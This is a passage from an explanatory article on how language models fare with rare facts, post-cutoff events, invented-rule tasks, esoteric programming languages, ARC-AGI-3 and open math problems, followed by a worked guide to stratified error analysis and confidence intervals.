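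Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting. For a phrase x in a question and a related phrase y in the answer, they computed

P(y | x) = (documents with both x and y) / (occurrences of x)

and compared this with the probability that the model gave to y. The two were most strongly correlated for trivia questions. The correlation was weaker for MMLU and not significant for translation.

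These findings conflict with Razeghi and colleagues' result if frequency means only how often particular numbers appear. They fit McCoy and colleagues' results quite well, because a procedure can be common or rare too. Thousands of web pages show how to calculate a slope, but few show how to decode a cipher with a shift of two. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that their models usually solved, so their study explains successes better than failures. They also sampled only five million documents, a small part of the training data, so they could have missed an influential document that contained the exact answer.

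### Events after the training cutoff

Comparing questions about events before and after the training cutoff avoids several of these problems, because a tester can be sure that later events are absent without seeing the training text. Whether an event falls before or after the cutoff also doesn't depend on how difficult the question about it is. A tester could turn off web search and ask who won the same football cup in each of the last ten years. A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff would be good evidence that missing text caused the errors.

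People keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. This shortage may affect a model's estimate of the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), OLMo 2's predictions of the current year partly followed how often different years appeared in its training text.

Elections are a hard test for deployed chatbots because voters need current information. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports that election officials and AI researchers put voting questions to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude, in early 2024 and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. Anthropic responded that it did not train its model often enough to provide real-time information about particular elections. Infrequent training cannot explain every error,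 since Google's Gemini denied that ZIP code 19121, which covers a long-established neighbourhood in Philadelphia, had a voting precinct.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that errors in 5.9% could mislead a voter. About one in three of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered equally often, the other four averaged about 7%. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results.

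The 13.9% figure combines "outdated" and "inaccurate" answers, so it does not show how many errors came from new facts. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were too late, but we can't tell from the error alone whether it used an old date, misread a web page or guessed. The large differences between chatbots suggest that new facts were not the only cause, since the new facts were the same for every chatbot. To separate the causes, a tester could record whether each correct answer had changed since the model's training cutoff, then ask every question with and without web search.

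AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes another test, in which the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, November 3, as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a postal ballot. The real deadline was a week earlier, as it had been in 2020 and 2024, so a model could have inferred it from text written years before.

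### What web search can repair

Search improves accuracy a great deal if it finds the right page. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and accuracy rose most for rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. When an ordinary keyword search supplied three paragraphs instead, accuracy still improved at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts.

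But search engines can also perform poorly on rare subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) examines dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and look for the closest match. These retrievers tend to miss some obscure people and places, even when the collection has a document about them. A chatbot that depends on such a retriever may fail on the same subjects as a model without one.

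Accurate pages about very recent events may not exist yet. In late October 2026, a video that was probably altered with AI made a false accusation against a Senate candidate. The monitoring company NewsGuard asked several chatbots about it, and Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews repeated the accusation. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available at the time. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had debunked the video, the chatbots cited the fact-checks.

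## Invented tasks given to finished models

A search tool can supply a missing fact, but it helps less when the task itself is new. Researchers can test how a finished model handles a new task by inventing one.

Researchers usually take a task that models do well and change one of its rules. For example, they may ask for sums in base 9, where a column carries at nine, instead of the usual base 10, where it carries at ten. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10, but in base 9 the right-hand column gives 5 + 6 = 9 + 2, so we write 2, carry 1 and get 82. A model that relies on remembered sums will tend to answer 81 both times, while one that has learned how carrying works can get both right. The base 10 version serves as a control, because a model that fails both may just be bad at addition.

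If accuracy drops on the altered version of a task, the model probably relied on precedents in its training data. But accuracy can also drop because the model misinterpreted the new rule, or because the rule makes the task harder for anyone. Much of the debate about these tests concerns that extra difficulty.

### Altered rules and random languages

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with altered rules. In one, Python numbered list positions from one instead of zero. In another, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares. The models often managed some of the altered tasks but consistently did worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues also asked the models simple questions about the new rules, and the answers suggested that misunderstanding the rules could not explain the whole drop.

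Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler question, called the Alice in Wonderland problem. "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4o got about 65% of the versions right and Claude 3 Opus about 43%, although both had high scores on standard benchmarks. Accuracy also varied widely when only N and M changed, even though the same rule applies to any numbers. The models did well on control questions of a similar form, so they could read the sentences and the numbers. Current models can probably solve the problem easily, and it has been public for more than two years.

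Both studies start from something familiar, so what the models learned in training can interfere. Kavi Gupta and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having a program generate small artificial languages at random. Each language is the set of strings that a simple machine accepts. The machine reads one letter at a time and is always in one of three states. For example, it might accept every string in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The language models saw examples and had to work out how the language continued. They did worse than n-gram models, which only count short sequences of letters in the same examples. The rules were very simple, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain the failure.

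### Familiar problems in obscure programming languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty, and had models solve the same problems in different programming languages. The easiest problems include adding two numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counts as correct only if its output is exactly right on six hidden tests.

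The models solved the problems in Python and JavaScript as a control, and then in five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made deliberately strange. All five can express any computation that Python can. Brainfuck, for instance, has eight commands and a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The program

`[->+<]`

adds one cell to its neighbour. The brackets repeat their contents until the current cell is zero. Each time, the program subtracts one from the current cell, moves right, adds one and moves back. If the cells start at 3 and 5, they end at 0 and 8. A program that adds two numbers typed by a user needs much more code, because it must also turn digits into numbers, handle minus signs and turn the result back into digits.

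Sharma and Chopra tested five models: GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included the language's documentation. For each language, the table shows the best score that any model reached with any of five prompting methods. It also shows the number of public projects tagged with that language on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a rough guide to how much of the language the training data contained.

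| Language | What a program looks like | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that move along a row of cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
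| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The best result was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4, which solved nine Befunge-98 problems when it could see the interpreter's output and try up to five times. All nine were at the easiest level, so even this low average hides the difference between 45% on the easy problems and 0% on the other 60.

Solved examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points from three examples. Their listed scores for each model and language give a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 solved problems out of 2,000 without examples to 31 with them. They contrast their result with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 study in which examples raised accuracy in the language Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth derives from Python, so its examples connect to something the models already know, while examples in Whitespace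 do not.

### Are these languages simply hard?

A skilled programmer would also be slower in Brainfuck than in Python, so the drop from 100% to 11% reflects both unfamiliarity with the languages and their difficulty. Sharma and Chopra give both as reasons why the benchmark is hard and call the exotic syntax the more important one.

In an appendix they nevertheless argue that a lack of training data is the main cause. They note that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and discovered new algorithms, and that models do well in less common ordinary languages such as Rust. These examples show that models can solve hard problems, but not that they would do well in Brainfuck after training on more of it. The Python scores had already ruled out the problems themselves as the source of difficulty.

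The number of GitHub projects also predicts the scores poorly. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Shakespeare is the rarest of the five, but models did slightly better in it than in Whitespace or Unlambda. With only five languages and so few solved problems, this is weak evidence either way.

The length of the programs supports the objection. In a later study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working Brainfuck program for adding two integers, but it took 24,500 bytes to do what Python does in one line. A shorter Brainfuck solution may exist, but writing thousands of symbols without a mistake is difficult even with a good knowledge of the language.

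Some of the errors do seem to come from unfamiliarity, though. Sharma and Chopra told models to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks in Whitespace programs, but the models still wrote visible characters, such as the marks that open a block of code. In Shakespeare programs, the models gave lines to characters who had not yet come on stage. Both rules are easy to understand and were in the documentation. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run. Its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran, and their most common error was computing the wrong thing.

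Sharma and Chopra concede that settling the matter would take a controlled experiment. Researchers would invent a small language and train models on different amounts of it while keeping its complexity fixed, much as in the experiments that withhold training material. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) meets part of this requirement by using a private invented language. Models receive a list of its symbols, one example program with its output, and 50 attempts to discover the rest. Keeping the language private makes earlier exposure very unlikely, but this design cannot measure how well a model would do after plenty of training on it.

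### The same problems with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got considerably different results in a June follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents, which are language models with software for editing files and running programs. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could run their code as often as they liked, keep useful files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, they learned how many hidden tests they had passed, but not which ones.

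The next table compares the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs in ordinary Python projects. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
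| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The agents were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points apart on the unfamiliar languages. The bottom row may combine scores from two models, because the study's settings list the identifier of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, for the agent labeled Kimi K2.5. Without that row, the agents would still be 75 points apart on the unfamiliar languages.

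The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, a method Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. When asked to add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced the 24,500-byte program that passed. In Python, an agent can name a memory cell and write the steps for addition once. In raw Brainfuck, it has to track every cell's position, and one wrong symbol can ruin everything after it.

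When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. Generators in JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python ones, except that Opus 4.6 solved only 55 problems with Rust. Sharma and colleagues say on a web page about the study that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare. However, their paper describes a script as necessary for Whitespace, because ordinary editing tends to corrupt the invisible characters, so it is unclear what the ban meant for that language.

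GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so its Brainfuck results show how much the setting matters.

| Setting for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with the interpreter's output | 5 |
| Coding agent, generators forbidden | 29 |
| Coding agent, generators allowed | 79 |

A tester who saw only the first row would conclude that GPT-5.4 cannot program in Brainfuck, but this is true only in that setting, and the last row shows that the model can do it in another. For a developer, the relevant setting is the one in which people will use the model. A chatbot that answers in one go may fail on a request that the same model would handle easily as an agent.

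The results also help address the objection about hard languages. GPT-5.4 solved nearly everything once it could use tools, so it must have been able to learn enough about Brainfuck from its training and the documentation. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from having to write long, fragile programs with few chances to check them.

Tools alone were not enough, however. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same tools and solved only about one in twenty Brainfuck problems. When Sharma and colleagues raised the limit on how many times an agent could run its code on each problem, Opus 4.6 did better, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs.

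They also tried giving the winning strategy to other agents. Written advice to build a generator left Sonnet 4.6 at 12 solved Brainfuck problems and raised GPT-5.4 mini only from 5 to 8. A small library of working Python code for building generators, with no solutions to the test problems, raised Sonnet 4.6 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini to 53. Haiku 4.5 reached only 7 with the library. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could use the necessary code but could not write it themselves.

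Generators turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The agent writes Python, and fixed rules translate it. This works only if the task has a familiar equivalent and there is a reliable way to detect mistakes. A doctor who asks a model about a new drug has no interpreter that would reveal a wrong answer.

All these languages are public, and the agents may have seen programs in them during training, perhaps even generators. Sharma and colleagues therefore do not claim that the tasks were strictly new. Both studies predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models probably do better without tools, but with GPT-5.4 the best agents already had almost no room to improve. Sharma and Chopra planned to update the benchmark in November 2026 with at least 40 private problems.

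### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games that, unlike programming languages, come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people had solved all 135 games at launch, while every leading model scored below 1%.

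The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a human player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for solving that level is

min(1, (h/a)²).

h is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that completes every level but takes twice that many actions scores 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model failed to finish.

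Scores rose quickly. The table gives results for the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and for setups that carry over a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.25% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
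| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. As with Brainfuck, much of the difference comes from the test setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%. The 7.8% and 38.3% scores may not cover the same games, since OpenAI's title mentions a tripling and the second score is almost five times the first.

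ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides a cleaner comparison, using games that are not public. In the standard setup, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 98.4% at both effort settings. Longer reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. It wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

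Developers can also add software that contains a solution to a particular game, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model will do on new games. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with such hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, therefore objects to software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost.

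With ARC-AGI-3 scores this high, invented rules no longer reliably make the best models fail. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only applying known ones.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics already offers evidence about new ideas, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written.

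In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in a post called *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. Her assessment is strong evidence that a model can produce something without a close precedent, because she is one of the people most likely to recognise a precedent if there were one.

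Other proofs build more visibly on earlier ideas. According to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), researchers used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of Hugo Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture. This case states that eight smaller copies of a solid without dents are always enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because a smaller cube in the same orientation cannot contain two of its corners. The AI found the proof with minimal human involvement, and a second system checked it in Lean. The proof is new, but it uses Vladimir Boltyansky's known reformulation of the problem in terms of how many directions of light are needed to illuminate the solid's whole surface.

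An "open" problem may also have a forgotten solution. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study in which a Gemini-based agent worked on 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. It settled 13 of them, but eight of its answers had already been published and only five seemed to be new. Researchers who test models on open problems therefore need to search the literature, just as they need to search the training data for other tests.

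A model can achieve these successes and still fail often, since a mathematician needs only one correct proof. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a checker such as Lean recognises every correct proof. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The same model would score 1% on a benchmark, and someone who asked once and could not check the answer would almost certainly get a wrong one.

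These proofs are also new answers to familiar questions, since mathematicians have written about Hadwiger's conjecture for decades. They are weaker evidence of how a model handles questions whose words or rules are new to it. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but did badly on simple puzzle games until OpenAI changed how the model kept its reasoning.

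Whether a model can formulate its own problems has little bearing on whether it can answer a question nobody has answered before. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov objects that AI has so far solved problems people posed and has not shown that it can formulate its own, which may be an important limit on AI as a scientist.

### Does success carry over to other unfamiliar tasks?

An agent that does well on one new task may fail at the next. Haiku 4.5 solved 81.3% of the problems in Whitespace but only 5.0% of the same problems in Brainfuck. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both scored 80.0% on Befunge-98, but Sonnet was 65 points behind on Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 scored 99.7% with tools on the four languages, but only 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. These last two tests had very different setups and scoring rules, so the different kind of novelty doesn't fully explain the gap.

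Familiar benchmarks sometimes predict scores on the unfamiliar languages better than one might expect. Sharma and colleagues also list their six agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style programming problems. The correlation with the agents' average on the unfamiliar languages works out at 0.86 for Terminal-Bench, 0.71 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.42 for LiveCodeBench. Terminal-Bench may predict best because, like the unfamiliar-language tasks, it rewards running commands and reacting to errors. Six agents are too few to rank the benchmarks, but the correlations suggest that SWE-bench Verified narrowed the differences between agents without hiding them completely.

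Models can also become familiar with a new kind of test once developers know its format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares ARC-AGI-3 with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record, but its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, where it scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, although the results cannot establish what data Anthropic used.

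*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025) examined the question more systematically. Its researchers fine-tuned models and repeatedly tested them during training, both on familiar data and on several out-of-distribution test sets. Scores on two such sets may rise together simply because the model is getting better at everything. To remove this effect, the researchers used partial correlation:

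r(A, B given Z) = (r_AB − r_AZ · r_BZ) / √((1 − r_AZ²)(1 − r_BZ²)).

A and B are the scores on two unfamiliar test sets, Z is the score on familiar data, and each r is an ordinary correlation. If A and B correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with Z, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. The correlation between A and B then comes entirely from general progress, and once Z is known, a good score on A gives no extra reason to expect a good score on B.

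The study found no consistent pattern for OLMo 2 and OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The same two test sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another. The models were relatively small and were tested during fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to comparisons between finished commercial models, which differ much more in general ability.

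## Stratified error analysis: finding the inputs that fail

Success on one unfamiliar task is a poor predictor of success on the next, so developers have to look for failures among the kinds of input their own users will send. Stratified error analysis means examining errors separately for each kind of input, or stratum. In its basic form, it needs only outputs, people who can judge them and simple arithmetic.

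### A test of 500 museum labels

Suppose a museum fine-tunes a language model to turn catalogue entries into short labels for visitors. The fine-tuning data covers paintings, coins, ceramics and furniture, but not the museum's musical instruments. The staff draw 500 entries at random from the whole catalogue as a test. Before they look at any outputs, they choose five properties that might cause trouble and decide how to measure them:

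- Unseen theme: the entry describes a musical instrument.
- Unseen word: the entry contains a word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data.
- Many tokens per word: the entry is in the top tenth of the test by number of tokens divided by number of words.
- Low similarity: a separate program turns every entry into a vector and finds the closest fine-tuning example. This stratum is the tenth of the test whose closest examples are least similar.
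- After the cutoff: the museum acquired the object after the model's training cutoff.

"Unseen" refers only to the fine-tuning data here, since the pretrained model has certainly read about violins.

The staff choose the strata before looking at the errors because people who start with the errors can nearly always find something that several errors share, even if the errors are random. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) give similar advice in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. The staff also store the five properties with each test item, because testers can evaluate a subset only if the metadata identifies it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) makes the same point about medical images.

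Two people then read each output without knowing its strata and record its main error, if it has one. The next table illustrates the categories with an entry about a spruce lute from Padua, restrung in 1890.

| Error | Example of a faulty label |
|---|---|
| Unknown token | "A spruce UNK from Padua, restrung in 1890" |
| Omission | "A spruce lute from Padua" |
| Substitution of a familiar value | "A porcelain lute from Padua, restrung in 1890" |
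| Fluent misunderstanding | "A spruce lute, made in Padua in 1890" |
| Refusal | "I don't have enough information about this object" |

A model with a modern vocabulary should rarely produce an unknown token, so the staff also count broken characters in that category.

Finally, they count the errors of each type in each stratum. These are the invented results.

| Stratum | Outputs | Unknown token | Omission | Substitution | Misunderstanding | Refusal | Any error |
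|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen theme | 20 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 12 (60%) |
| Unseen word | 60 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 14 (23%) |
| Many tokens per word | 50 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 (18%) |
| Low similarity | 50 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 14 (28%) |
| After the cutoff | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| None of these | 360 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 17 (5%) |
| Whole test | 500 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 40 (8%) |

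The model gets 92% of all labels right but only 40% of the labels for instruments. Instrument labels make up 4% of the test but account for 30% of the errors.

The errors suggest that the model tends to replace unfamiliar values with ones from its fine-tuning data. It did this in seven of the 20 instrument labels, as Kale and Roy's Czech model did with restaurants, but in only five of the other 480 labels. The museum could add instruments to the fine-tuning data, or write a program that checks whether every value in the entry appears in the label. The program would miss the three misunderstandings, because those labels contain the right values in the wrong relation.

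The model made no errors on recent acquisitions, probably because the entry supplies all the facts. A chatbot answering questions about the same objects from memory might do much worse.

### Overlapping strata and difficult inputs

The rows of the table overlap, so errors caused by one property can be attributed to another. Of the 60 entries with an unseen word, 15 also describe instruments, and separating the two properties changes the results.

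| | Familiar theme | Unseen theme |
|---|---|---|
| No unseen word | 23 errors in 435 (5%) | 3 errors in 5 (60%) |
| Unseen word | 5 errors in 45 (11%) | 9 errors in 15 (60%) |

Most of the 23% error rate for unseen words comes from the instruments. In familiar themes, unseen words have a somewhat higher error rate than seen ones, but five errors are too few to rule out chance.

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks that detect abnormalities in mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but density did affect false alarms.

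Strata can also differ in difficulty. Suppose that 14 of the 20 instrument entries contain at least six facts, compared with 60 of the other 480. In familiar themes, the model makes errors on 15% of these long entries and 4.5% of the shorter ones. If it handled instruments equally well, we would expect 14 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.045, or about 2.4 errors in 20. Length could therefore explain an error rate of about 12%, but not 60%.

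This adjustment accounts only for the difficulty that the staff measured. A stronger test, as in the experiments that withhold material, would compare the model with a second one whose fine-tuning data includes instruments.

### What 20 outputs can establish

A rate based on 20 outputs is imprecise. The usual 95% interval for an observed rate p in n outputs is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 12 errors in 20, this gives 39% to 81%. For zero errors in 20, it gives 0% to 0%, but 20 correct outputs don't show that the model never fails on recent acquisitions. A model with a true error rate of 10% would produce 20 outputs without an error 12% of the time, since 0.9^20 = 0.12.

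Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two better methods for small tests. One is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The other is a Bayesian interval, which treats every error rate as equally likely before the test. For zero errors in 20, both methods give an upper limit of about 16%.

| Errors | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
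|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–0% | 0–16% |
| 12 of 20 | 39–81% | 39–78% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | 50–69% |

Even the lower limit of the error rate for instruments is far above the 6% rate for other objects, so the museum can be confident that the model does worse on instruments, but it can't tell whether the model fails on two-fifths of them or three-quarters.

In simulated tests with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. Both the usual and the Wilson intervals assume that the items are independent. If ten of the museum's 20 instruments were nearly identical violins, the model would probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, so the test would provide less information than one with 20 independent items.

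To plan a test, the museum can work out how many outputs it needs to detect a gap of a given size. The standard error of the difference between two error rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

A gap in error rates is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Chance can make the observed gap smaller than the true one, so the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time. That takes 59 outputs in each group if the true error rates are 10% and 30%, and 95 if they are 40% and 60%.

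The museum has 480 other outputs for comparison, so 43 instruments would be enough to detect a gap between 10% and 30%. With only 20 instruments, it would miss such a gap about half the time. Many existing benchmarks are too small for this kind of analysis. FrontierMath, for instance, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories contain fewer than three problems.

### False alarms from many comparisons

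The museum's table has five strata and five types of error, which makes 25 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the property has no effect. If all 25 were independent and none of the properties had an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%.

The omissions in entries with many tokens per word could be such a case. There were five in 50 outputs, compared with nine in the other 450. If the number of tokens per word made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about 0.8% of tests. But the museum made 24 other comparisons, any of which could also have produced a striking result by chance.

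The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, so each result needs a probability below 0.2%. The omissions are then no longer significant, but the substitutions in instrument labels easily are. The correction works even when strata overlap, but it makes real gaps harder to detect, so the earlier example would need 116 outputs per group instead of 59.

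A less strict method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings. The tester sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 k/m.

The k smallest results then count as findings. By this rule, the omissions stay on the list.

Bonferroni's method suits a final report, while Benjamini and Hochberg's suits a search for problems that someone will investigate further. In this case, the museum could collect 50 new entries with many tokens per word and 50 ordinary ones, and compare only their omissions, which would need no correction because it is a single planned comparison.

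### Testing more of the rare inputs

A random sample wastes effort on common inputs. To find 100 instruments by chance, the museum would have to check about 2,500 labels. It can instead select 100 instruments and 400 other objects.

Suppose the model now makes 60 errors on the instruments and 23 on the other objects. The raw error rate for the test is 83/500, or 16.6%, but this is misleading because instruments are only 4% of the catalogue. Weighting each group by its real share gives

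0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 5.75% = 7.9%.

With the same amount of reading, the museum narrows the Wilson interval for instruments, its weak category, from 39–78% to 50–69%. The overall estimate loses almost no precision, and its standard error remains about 1.1 percentage points.

If visitors mostly ask for labels in the instrument room, 4% is the wrong weight, so the museum should publish the separate error rates too.

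### Hidden strata in medical images

The museum could name its strata in advance, but often nobody knows what the failures have in common. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as one sign of a collapsed lung.

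They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test already had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated rather than untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

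Reading through the errors like this is called error auditing. It can reveal subgroups that nobody expected, but the reader has to notice the pattern, and rare patterns are easy to miss. The museum instead labelled subgroups in advance, which finds only the ones experts think of. Labelling worked well for a network that detected hip fractures. It showed that the network found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone.

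A model can do better on a rare subgroup than on a common one. In X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the AUC for them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labelers had often missed it.

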